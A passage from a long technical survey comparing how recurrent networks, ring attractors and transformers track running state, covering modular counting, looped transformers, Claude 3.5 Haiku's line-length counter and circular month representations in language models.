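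Howe trained these networks on sequences of 32 steps, with and without the added vector, and tested them up to step 512. On parity and three tasks with permutations of four or five objects, the standard networks were perfect at step 32 but had a median accuracy of 0.20 to 0.50 at step 512. Without the added vector, the median at step 512 was 1.00 on all four tasks. Both versions are affine, so the theorem applies to both, and neither can correct an error. Their accuracy differs because they make different errors.

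The added vector harmed even networks that started with an exact solution. When Howe let it grow from zero during further training, accuracy at step 512 on permutations of five objects fell to 0.23. Removing the vector after training restored accurate tracking in 18 of 20 ordinarily trained networks with the fewest reflections that could solve their task. These networks had already learned the right reflections, but adding the vector disturbed the state.

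Ebrahimi and Memisevic found something similar for modular sums. Their rotation models performed at chance on long sequences when they included additive terms. Without those terms, the models scored at least 0.98 for every modulus up to 25 in this comparison, much better than the rotation model in their main experiment.

Sums modulo 3 were the exception in Howe's experiment. Even without the added vector, the median accuracy at step 512 was 0.34, about chance, and with four reflections per step it was 0.00. Accuracy far below chance suggests systematic drift, because if every sequence ends up about 120 degrees too far round, every answer is wrong. A few networks still reached 1.00.

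It is not clear why the cycle drifts when the permutation tasks do not. Howe points out that a cycle needs only one kind of rotation, which can take any nearby angle, while the permutation tasks impose several constraints that do not commute. For a cycle of three, an average error below 1.9 degrees per step goes unnoticed over 32 steps, but over 512 steps the limit falls to about 0.12 degrees.

One remedy is to round the angles after training. Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in Time*, start from the fact that inputs combine in the same way as the transitions they cause. If five inputs of 1 amount to no change, the five corresponding rotations must together leave the readout unchanged. Mathematically, the memory is a representation of the group of operations it tracks. For a cycle of *n* states, the rotations should therefore be multiples of 360/*n* degrees.

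Shikder and colleagues trained a network to track steps forwards and backwards around a cycle of five positions, without telling it how many positions there were. They then rounded the learned rotations to the nearest *n*th of a turn, using the smallest *n* that gave perfect answers on validation data. This was *n* = 5, which made each rotation a multiple of 72 degrees. After training on sequences of length 3 to 40, the rounded network was perfect on lengths of 40 to 256 in all five runs. A similar model without rounding scored 90 per cent, but that result came from a different study, so rounding may not be the only reason for the gap.

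Rounding also makes it possible to prove that the network gives the right answer at every length, because the state can then take only finitely many values. It is enough to check each reachable combination of state and correct answer. With five states and five answers, there are at most 25 combinations.

Shikder and colleagues prove that a network whose transitions are close to exact gives the right answer for any sequence shorter than *r*/ε, where *r* is the distance a state can move without changing the answer and ε is the largest error in a transition. For six points on a circle of radius 1 and an error of 0.5 degrees per transition, *r* is 0.5 and ε is about 0.0087, so the network is guaranteed to be right for 57 steps. In the worked example, the accumulated error reaches the midpoint between neighboring points at step 60.

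Exact rotation is still neutrally stable, though on a computer this may hardly matter. If rounding added a ten-millionth of a radian per step, always in the same direction, a count modulo 6 would go wrong after about five million steps. But a single disturbance that turns the state by 40 degrees makes every later answer wrong, however precise the rotations are.

### Wells at the right places

A memory for arbitrary angles needs neutral stability, but a count modulo 6 is safest in six separate wells. The pull towards a few fixed angles that makes a head-direction memory inaccurate keeps a count accurate. The wells must match the count's states in number and position, so an imperfect ring that happens to have seven wells would be of little use for counting modulo 6.

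He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, add wells to a ring attractor that holds an activity bump. A weak additional input with the shape cos(pθ) creates *p* evenly spaced wells around the ring. To count, the network receives a pulse that moves the bump forward by one well, as the velocity input moves it in the ordinary model. The wells reduce the ring's symmetry from rotations by any angle to rotations by a whole number of wells.

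If the ring has wells, the pulse that moves the bump does not have to be exact. With six wells, a pulse that moves the bump by between 30 and 90 degrees leaves it closest to the next well, where it settles if it has enough time. On a ring without wells, a pulse that is 1 per cent too strong adds an error of 0.6 degrees per step, so the count is wrong after 50 steps.

He and Wu measured how often noise made the rings slip to a wrong position, with and without wells. At a noise level of 0.8 in their model's units, rings without wells slipped in 12 per cent of steps. Rings with wells did not slip once in 32,000 steps at levels up to 0.8. Their theory predicts that slips become exponentially rarer as the wells get deeper, but never impossible. He and Wu built these rings by hand and trained only the network that controls them, so the result shows how well the design works but not that training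 would find it.

Several small rings can replace one large one. If the same pulses drive a ring with two wells and a ring with three, the pair counts modulo 6. After five pulses, the rings stand at 1 and 2, a combination that no other count from 0 to 5 produces. The wells are then 90 and 60 degrees from the midpoints between them, instead of 30 degrees in a single ring with six wells. Rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 wells have 28 wells in total and can distinguish 2,310 counts. The harmonics in the rotation models can divide up a cycle in the same way, but they have no wells to correct their angles.

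In *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks*, Brownell (2026) tried to train the steps as well. The network first learned ten stable bumps for the digits 0 to 9, then learned connections that moved the activity from each digit to the next, and from 9 back to 0, without a separate velocity signal. Brownell compared neurons arranged in a ring with neurons arranged along a folded line.

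In tests of 40 time steps, the standard version of the ring scored 100 per cent and the standard version of the folded line scored at least 94.5 per cent. But a network could pass these tests by activating the right digit briefly, without holding it, so Brownell then ran the networks for 120 time steps and scored only the late activity. The ring still scored 100 per cent, while the folded line scored 84 to 88 per cent. The folded line's errors were concentrated where the line has a break, especially at the step from 9 to 0.

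Even the ring network did not learn to count in both directions. When Brownell trained steps of +1 and −1, either together or one after the other, one direction often dominated, some bumps were hard to move, and the networks made persistent off-by-one errors. The approach of He and Wu avoids this problem by moving the bump with external pulses, so a pulse in the opposite direction moves it back.

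Ordinary networks can develop discrete states without a built-in ring. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on the parity of every sequence of up to ten zeros and ones. At first, the network gave different sequences different hidden states, like the branches of a tree. Later, many of these states merged until only a finite number remained. At that point the network began to generalize, and remained accurate on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

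All 103,460 pairs of states that merged required the same answers for every possible continuation. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. If one state gives the right answer and a nearby state doesn't, moving the second towards the first can be the quickest way to correct its answer. They did not test whether the states return after being pushed, so the merging is only indirect evidence of wells. The noise test by Chung and colleagues is more direct evidence, but it was for the three-object task.

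A nonlinear update can create wells, but training does not always produce them. In Ebrahimi and Memisevic's experiments, an ordinary nonlinear network scored 0.98 for sums modulo 10 at length 500, but only 0.37 for modulus 25 and 0.07 for modulus 50. An LSTM also failed at 25 and 50. A bilinear model made of freely learned 2 × 2 blocks scored 1.00 for every modulus, even though its update is linear for a given input and so cannot pull its state into wells. With 50 states, harmonic-1 wells would be only 7.2 degrees apart, and accurate rotations may be easier to learn than 50 separate wells. State-dependent updates also rule out the exact parallel computation that makes affine models fast to train.

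## How a transformer carries a running state

The recurrent networks in the previous section feed their hidden state back into themselves at every step. An ordinary transformer has no such loop. Information at a token position moves up through the layers and never returns to a lower layer, so there is no single state for the network to hold steady, rotate by 60 degrees or pull back to a stable point. This is the main objection to comparing a language model with a ring attractor.

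Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, work out the consequence for a state that depends on the previous state and the current input:

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

A layer can read only what lower layers have produced, at its own position and at earlier ones. If layer 1 computes the state after the first input, layer 2 is the earliest that can compute the state after the second, and layer 3 the state after the third. Every update moves the state one layer higher, until no layers are left. *Staircase Attention for Recurrent Processing of Sequences* (2021) describes the same limit, noting that attention can reach a hidden state far back in the text but updating that state takes another layer.

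A transformer's limited depth can cause errors long before the model runs out of layers. Mozer and colleagues describe an example from research on Gemma 2 9B. After a sentence about a man with a fishing pole, the vector for "bank" is ambiguous in the early layers and represents a river bank only in deeper ones. The early layers at later positions cannot use that result, so the model may still answer that the man will probably find a cash machine there.

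### Three routes from one state to the next

State can pass from layer to layer within one token. Depth then corresponds to time, and the vector each block adds corresponds to a velocity input. Because a block's output depends on the vector it receives, a later layer could in principle correct an earlier layer's error. But each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step.

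In a transformer, attention carries information between positions. Position in the text plays the role of time, and tokens that change the stored value, such as "two days later", play the role of velocity inputs. The model can update a state computed at an earlier position, which uses another layer each time, or recompute the state from the original inputs.

The last route for carrying state is the text the model writes. Each written token re-enters at the bottom layer, so the state can pass through the layers again. Time is the number of tokens written, and the velocity input is the next change to apply. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) constructs transformers with a constant number of layers that solve long problems this way, computing each new symbol from the input and everything written so far. The vectors in this construction need more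 dimensions as the number of steps grows.

Writing a state down also removes small errors. Suppose a model counts days by writing out each one. Its activations may represent Friday slightly inaccurately, but the token "Friday" is always the same, so the inaccuracy disappears when the token returns as input. In this respect, writing out the state resembles using a ring of discrete attractors. But a large error produces the wrong day, which then stays in the text.

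| System or route | What plays the part of time | What plays the part of the velocity input | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring attractor | Time | Angular velocity | Drift and noise |
| Layer to layer | Layers passed | The vector that each block adds | A fixed number of layers |
| Attention to earlier positions | Position in the text | Tokens that change the value | One layer per update, unless the model recomputes the state |
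| Written output | Tokens written | The next change to apply | Wrong tokens remain in the text |

Writing down a state helps only if the model uses it. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a secret number and respond to guesses. It wrote 42 in its reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, but then also answered "lower" to a guess of 42.

### Updating a count or computing it again

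Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, directly compared the two ways of using earlier positions. Their networks read 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, then a trigger token, and had to produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens before stopping. They trained GRUs, LSTMs and two-layer transformers to more than 99 per cent accuracy.

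Most of the recurrent networks' behaviour fitted a single count that rises by one with each demonstration token and falls by one with each response. In a GRU, the hidden state moved in steps along a line before the trigger and back along a parallel line after it. The team could transfer the count from one sequence to another by swapping part of the hidden state. In GRUs trained on a version of the task with the same token in both phases, more than 95 per cent of these swaps produced the correct new number of responses, if the team allowed the count to overlap with other variables in the hidden state.

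In the transformers, Grant and colleagues replaced the entire vector at the latest position, after the first layer, with one from a different sequence. If the vector held a running count, the model should have continued as if it were in the other sequence. But the replacement did not change the behavior of transformers without position signals. These models recomputed the count at every step by assigning +1 to each demonstration token and −1 to each response token and summing over the whole sequence. Transformers with position signals could partly rely on position instead, unless the training data made position uninformative. Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer with too few attention layers cannot use a cumulative state.

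A recurrent network that miscounts at one step carries the error forward, whereas a transformer that recomputes the count starts again from the unchanged tokens at the next position. If the gerbil mother worked this way, she would have to remember every turn and add them up whenever she needed a direction, but she would have no stored heading for an experimenter to push.

### How trained transformers track permutations

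A sum of +1s and −1s is easy to recompute because the order of the inputs doesn't matter. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied the harder task from the previous section, tracking three or five objects as they are rearranged. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from doing the swaps in reverse order.

The team considered four algorithms. The sequential algorithm applies one rearrangement per layer. The parallel algorithm uses a fixed number of layers for sequences of any length, but no such method is known for five objects. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then the pairs into groups of four, and so on. The parity-associative algorithm first computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which halves the possible answers, and then combines groups to find which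 of the remaining answers is correct.

The associative algorithm can add the inputs 4, 5, 3 and 2 modulo 6 in two layers. The first layer computes 4 + 5 = 3 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the second computes 3 + 5 = 2. Each intermediate result is the total change over part of the sequence, not a state that the count has passed through. Each layer doubles the number of inputs covered, so 7 layers are enough for 100 inputs.

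Li and colleagues used patching and probing to distinguish the algorithms. For patching, they ran the model on one of two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. At a single layer, they replaced the activations from the start up to some position with those from the other sequence. If the model's answer switched to that of the other sequence, the replaced activations still contained the relevant information. They repeated this at every layer and position to follow that information through the network. For probing, they trained linear classifiers to read the current order of the objects, or just its parity, from each layer.

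| Algorithm | Layers for 100 inputs | Length of the start that must be replaced | Share of positions where a probe finds the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | About 100 | Grows by one position per layer | Grows by a fixed amount per layer |
| Parallel | The same for any length | Jumps to the whole sequence after a few layers | Jumps to 100 per cent after a few layers |
| Associative | 7 | Doubles with each layer | Doubles with each layer |
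| Parity-associative | About 7 | Doubles if both sequences have the same parity; otherwise jumps to the whole sequence | Doubles for the order; jumps early for parity |

The main experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. The team trained it further on sequences of 100 rearrangements. The trained models always matched either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which one the model learned, and training on parity first made the parity-associative algorithm more likely.

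Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updating. The task partly explains this, because Pythia-160M has 12 layers and could not have applied 100 rearrangements at one per layer. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative, because the model could have used it for three objects. The signatures are necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm, so the actual mechanism may be messier than the algorithm it matches.

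In parity-associative models for three objects, the vectors for the six possible orders formed a triangular prism. One direction encoded the parity, and three clusters in the plane perpendicular to it encoded the remaining information about the order. The network reached these clusters by combining partial results rather than by moving from one cluster to the next, although their arrangement around a centre could easily be mistaken for a small ring with three wells.

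A push in such a network would also shift some later totals and leave others unchanged. In an idealized associative algorithm for sums, each position adds the partial sum from 1 position earlier, then from 2, 4 and 8 positions earlier in successive layers. Suppose a researcher adds 1 to the partial sum at position 8 after the second layer, when it covers positions 5 to 8. The totals at positions 8, 12, 16 and every fourth position after that rise by 1, while those at positions 9, 10 and 11 stay the same because they use other partial sums. In a ring attractor, the same push would shift the stored value at every later moment.

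Larger models also seem not to update state step by step when they process ordinary language. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of situations that changed several times. The models gathered the information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating a representation of the situation from token to token, or of the part relevant to the question from layer to layer.

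### What a fixed number of layers allows

The models trained by Li and colleagues were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, but their accuracy dropped steeply on longer ones. Some limit is expected when the state to track is the order of five objects. A transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits with a constant number of layers can solve. Tracking the order of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through sequences of every length.

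The required depth grows only logarithmically, however, so with the associative algorithm 10 layers are enough for 1,000 inputs and 20 for a million. Mozer and colleagues point out that such results show which solutions exist, not whether training finds them. In an experiment in *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), transformers of fixed depth failed to track five objects even at the lengths they had trained on. But the pretrained models of Li and colleagues succeeded at length 100, so the outcome evidently depends a lot on the model and its training.

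Cyclic counts are easier because sums modulo 6 do not depend on the order of the inputs. A model can count how many times each input occurs and work out the remainder in a constant number of layers. The problem is precision. Attention computes averages, so one additional 1 among 10,000 tokens changes the answer but shifts the average by only 0.0001.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tasks between these extremes and tests models on sequences with up to 64,000 state changes. It concludes that understanding much real-world source code requires more state tracking than current language models can express or have learned.

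### The line-length counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed account of a running count in a large language model concerns ordinal state. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to work out the length of the current line, the text's line width and whether the next word will fit.

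The team wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. In the main example, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including the space and the full stop, so the model should start a new line.

A linear regression on the residual stream after an early layer predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. However, when the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of its variance. This is a one-dimensional representation manifold because the count alone determines the position along the curve, even though the curve bends through six dimensions.

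The team also used a sparse dictionary, a method that breaks activations into features, each active only in certain contexts. Ten features cover the character count in overlapping ranges. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate the count. The ranges widen at higher counts. Classifiers trained to read the count had a typical error of 5 characters, so the model's estimate is not exact.

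To test whether the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activity in the curve's subspace at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but changed little elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they then went to three adjacent early layers, subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Making this change only within the curve's six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

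### How attention heads count characters

An attention block contains several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Five heads in the first layer do most of the counting. Near the start of a line, each of them attends to the previous newline token. After a number of tokens that differs from head to head, it begins to spread its attention over the tokens after the newline.

How much attention the newline gets therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains, and tokens average about four characters. For example, a head might attend only to the newline for the first 4 tokens and then be able to cover 12 more. If the newline gets all the attention, the head contributes evidence for about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. If the newline gets none, the line must be at least 16 tokens long, so the head contributes evidence for about 64 characters. The head also corrects for tokens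 within its range that are longer or shorter than average.

Each first-layer head gives a coarse estimate of the count. Its output lies almost on a straight line, and the sum of several such outputs forms the curve. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding second-layer heads, for 11 heads in total, raises this to 0.97. The second-layer heads use the first layer's estimate and attend to the tokens again.

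To detect the end of the line, the model compares the current count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve at the newline tokens. The key and query weights of a "boundary head" rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count matches a slightly larger line width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when only a few characters are left, whatever the line width. A curve is more useful here than a single number because the match between points on two suitably rotated curves can peak at a chosen difference, while the product of two numbers keeps growing as the numbers do.

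A single boundary head produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines about three heads with different offsets to distinguish them. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

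### Place cells without path integration

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. On a straight track, place cells cover the positions with overlapping ranges, as the count features do. The features that detect the end of a line resemble boundary cells, which fire at a certain distance from a wall. Both comparisons reasonably describe how the model represents position. Head-direction cells have the same kind of overlapping tuning, although head direction wraps around and the line count does not.

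The attention heads estimate the character count again at each position from the newline and the tokens after it, so the count lasts only as long as those tokens are available to attention. The heads do not add each token's length to the previous position's count, as an attractor network would do with a velocity input. Because each position has its own copy of the count, the team changed it at the last two tokens in the "aluminum" example, keeping the first 6 characters lower than the second so that the two would be consistent.

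An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports this account. They inserted the characters "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, and this disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. The characters mark a position in files that list changes to code, and some heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to "@@". Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The pairs with strong effects were mainly ones common in code, and these often drew attention away from the newline. A path integrator would not be disrupted in this way, because it does not need to look back at its starting point.

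The boundary heads' rotation is the closest match to a ring attractor's moving bump, since both shift a value along a curve. But in a ring attractor, a velocity signal controls the size of the shift, and the network keeps the result. A boundary head applies a fixed shift once to compare two counts and leaves the stored count unchanged.

Gurnee and colleagues also simulate 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its nearest neighbours and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled closed curve much like the one in the model. Each point stands for the vector of one count, and the forces are a way of searching for a good arrangement of all 100 vectors. The simulation explains why a curve that keeps many values distinguishable in a few dimensions should have ripples. It does not describe how activations change while the model runs, and the attraction between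 points is not evidence about whether a disturbed count would return to the curve. The boundary heads require a linear map that slides the curve along itself, but the simulated curves do not generally allow one, so the team used a separate construction, based on sine and cosine waves, to account for the sliding.

### Looped transformers

Some transformers feed a state back into the same layers. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a few initial layers process the input, a block of layers runs repeatedly with the same weights, and final layers produce the prediction. Many versions also supply the processed input to the block on every pass, which researchers call input injection. Because every pass applies the same update rule, we can ask whether the state settles, drifts or returns after being perturbed. Time here is the number of passes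 through the loop, and the text stays the same throughout.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind, Huginn, and tracked its states over 128 passes. At many tokens, the state converged to a fixed point. At others it orbited, for example at the "3" in a mathematics question about a 3-egg omelette. A few states, called "sliders", drifted steadily in one direction. The team suggests that orbits might help with arithmetic and that the model might use sliders to count passes, but did not test either idea.

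In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) classified Huginn's behaviour at every token of a set of mathematics questions and found that orbits were rare. Without a system prompt (introductory instructions to the model), about 0.02 per cent of tokens failed to reach a fixed point. With the long prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots of orbits, the figure was 0.14 per cent, and nearly all of these tokens orbited. The percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but orbits were rare with every setting they tried.

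In the main comparison by Blayney and colleagues, three of the four looped models converged to fixed points, and the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. They also describe a "cyclic trajectory", in which the state moves from layer to layer within each pass and settles to a different value at each layer. The state returns to where it began after a full pass, so this is a fixed point of the whole loop rather than an orbit.

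Such a fixed point is an attractor, but it doesn't store an angle. Geiping and colleagues started the loop from several random states and found that it showed the same behaviour each time. A ring attractor must instead end up at different angles depending on where it starts. Since the looped model receives its input on every pass, it is more like a ring attractor with a landmark constantly in view, where the landmark determines the final angle. Orbits could in theory store information in their phase, but researchers would have to show that two states started at different phases stay apart and lead to different outputs.

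Input injection helps explain the convergence. Blayney and colleagues approximate one pass through the loop as:

new state = A × old state + B × input + nonlinear part

In a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix *A* had a magnitude of 0.48, so *A* alone would shrink a disturbance to less than a thousandth of its original size after ten passes. In a comparable model without input injection, *A* leaves the old state unchanged, which makes the state neutrally stable in every direction rather than only along a ring.

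The team tested the effect of *A* by replacing it with a single number in small models trained with at most 16 passes. Models with the number set to 0.25 remained stable for up to 128 passes, but with 1.0, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the trained range. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports that looped language models' performance usually peaks at a certain number of passes and then falls sharply.

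Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad designed their "Attractor Models" to converge. An ordinary transformer produces an initial output vector, and a second network refines it until it hardly changes. The second network receives the initial vector at every step so that different initial vectors do not all converge to the same result. During training, the initial vectors moved so close to the fixed points that the model could skip the refinement with little loss. Here "attractor" means a single resting state for each input, not a continuous family of states.

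Looping alone does not remove the depth limit for a running state. Mozer and colleagues explain that when a looped model processes all tokens in parallel, each update still needs a later pass than the one before, so the number of passes limits the number of updates. One pass per input would provide enough depth, but *The Lagrangian Brain* reports that a looped transformer that did this still made errors.

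The final state at one token can also serve as the starting state for the next. Geiping and colleagues found that this reduced the number of passes Huginn needed by one or two per token. But if the loop reaches the same fixed point from any start, the earlier state affects only how quickly the model gets there. To carry a value forward, the model would need several fixed points for the same input, and the previous state would have to determine which one it reaches. Mozer and colleagues suggest that a transformer whose deep layers feed back into its shallow layers at every token could track a state indefinitely and might develop attractor dynamics. Such a model would be slow to train because it would have to process the tokens one after another.

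## Do language models compute by moving around a circle?

Several language models represent weekdays and months as points on circles. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model in which researchers have traced this calculation most closely adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It could instead have rotated a point halfway around the month circle, much as a velocity input moves the bump in a ring attractor.

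### Circles of weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They broke activations down with sparse dictionaries, like the one used for the line-length counter, and grouped the features that pointed in similar directions. In both models, one group covered the days of the week and another the months. In plots of these groups, the days and months lay around circles in calendar order.

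The team then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B completed 143 of 144 month prompts and 29 of 49 weekday prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B completed 125 and 31. GPT-2 has circles for both months and weekdays but got only 10 and 8 prompts right, about as many as guessing would, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

To test whether Mistral and Llama use their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the token for the starting day. They fitted a plane in which the days form a circle, moved the activation to the point for a different day, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also moved the activation to points inside and outside the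 circle, and the results implied that the angle encodes the day.

Engels and colleagues conclude that the models use these circles to do modular arithmetic. But their intervention changes the starting day before the model combines it with the offset. It shows that later layers get the day from the circle, but it doesn't show how they add two or six to it.

### How word statistics produce a circle

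A circle of months can form without any calculation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from how often words appear near each other. In ordinary text, two months appear together more often than chance, by an amount that depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. That amount is about the same for January and February as for June and July.

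Let C(d) be this score for two months that are *d* months apart. Simple word-embedding models learn a vector for each word, and the dot product of two vectors approximates the score for the two words. If the scores depend only on distance around the year, waves around the year are eigenvectors of the table of scores:

Σ_j C(i − j) cos(30° × n × j) = λ_n cos(30° × n × i)

Here *i* and *j* are months numbered from 1 to 12, *n* is the number of times the wave repeats in a year, and λ_n is its eigenvalue. The same equation holds for sines. The coordinates of each month's vector are these waves, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. If the score falls smoothly with distance, the wave that repeats once a year is the largest. The two main coordinates of month *i* are then proportional to cos(30° × i) and sin(30° × i), so the months lie on a circle.

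For example, suppose that a month's score with itself is 3 and that the score for two different months falls by 1 for each month between them, down to −3 for months six months apart. The eigenvalue is 14.9 for the wave that repeats once, 0 for the wave that repeats twice and 2 for the wave that repeats three times. The circle accounts for 83 per cent of the variance. Years in history do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve with ripples for them, similar to the one for line length.

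The predicted shapes match the representations in large language models as well as in simple embeddings, and they are robust to missing data. When Karkada and colleagues erased all the scores between pairs of months from a table based on Wikipedia, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Their positions can be recovered from the months' scores with other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives the musical circle of fifths from the statistics of chords.

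*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found the month circle in a network trained only to compress and reconstruct a list of the words in a passage, a task that requires no date arithmetic. With 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 words, the months formed a circle, which let correlated words help reconstruct one another. With enough extra dimensions, each month got a nearly independent direction and the circle disappeared.

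### The case for rotation

On a circle of twelve months, each month takes up 30 degrees. If January is at 30 degrees, August is at 240. Adding six months rotates the point by 180 degrees to 420, which is the same angle as 60 degrees, or February. The offset acts as the velocity input, like the numbers that a recurrent network adds modulo 6. The same rule would work for all 144 questions, with no special case for the step from December to January.

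This is a reasonable guess because the circle already exists, moving the starting point around it changes the answer, and smaller transformers had learned to add by combining angles. If the guess is correct, the month circle should be present where the model combines the month with the offset, and questions that cross the end of the year should be no harder than others. The model's internal result should also be the same for offsets of 3 and 15, because both lead to the same point on a circle of twelve.

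### Small transformers that add angles

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarizes the best-known example, from research by Neel Nanda and colleagues. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, then worked out its algorithm from its weights and activations. The network represents the numbers *a* and *b* by the sines and cosines of the angles *wa* and *wb*, where *w* is a whole-number multiple of 360/113 degrees. It then combines them with the angle-addition formulas:

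cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Each possible answer *c* gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, which is 13 modulo 113. If *w* is 360/113 degrees, the angles for 55 and 71 are about 175.2 and 226.2 degrees. They add up to 401.4 degrees, or 41.4 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 13. The network used five different values of *w*, and only the right answer scored highly for all of them.

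These circles cannot come from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a similar network on data in which each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers appeared together more often than any others. The network was 94 per cent accurate when they kept only the sine and cosine directions of the number embeddings, but 3 per cent accurate when they removed only those directions. We cannot tell from a plot alone whether a network needs a circle for its calculation or the circle reflects word statistics.

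Later research showed that not all of the small networks use the "clock" algorithm described above. Some use a "pizza" algorithm, which works with the average of the two points rather than with products of sines and cosines. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder algorithm. For example, in one network that adds modulo 59, a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Such a neuron narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number, and groups of neurons with other spacings narrow it further.

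The choice of spacings seems to be partly accidental. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up with. The explanation also has limits, since *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports no clear periodic pattern for some harder modular polynomials.

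All these networks learned only modular arithmetic. A general language model can use other methods, including ordinary addition, and often cannot do explicit modular arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B could answer questions about months but not prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

### Successor heads

A component that advances a weekday by one may also be moving around the circle. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "first" into "second" and "January" into "February". They passed each word through the model's embedding, its first MLP block and a single head, then converted the head's output into scores for possible next words. In a successor head, the correct next item scores higher than every other item in its sequence for more than half of the words tested. They found such heads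 in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

A successor head takes one fixed step. Its input represents the current item, but its output raises the score of the next word, so the model can't simply feed the output back into the same head to take another step.

The features these heads use also suggest that the heads work with decimal numbers rather than a circle of months. One feature is active for 2, 32 and 172, as well as for "second", "twelve" and "February". When Gould and colleagues subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head predicted "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 53 per cent of cases for months and 89 per cent for numbers from 20 to 29. They did not work for weekdays.

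Edits towards a smaller digit mostly failed, because the heads are biased towards later items over earlier ones. A simple rotation around a circle would not have this bias, since one step back is as easy as one step forward.

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found a similar head that scored 87 per cent on numerals, compared with an average of 3 per cent for all heads. But models do not all continue sequences in the same way. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested three models, each with about a billion active parameters, on sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. In each model, Xu chose five heads by their attention patterns and replaced their outputs with averages.

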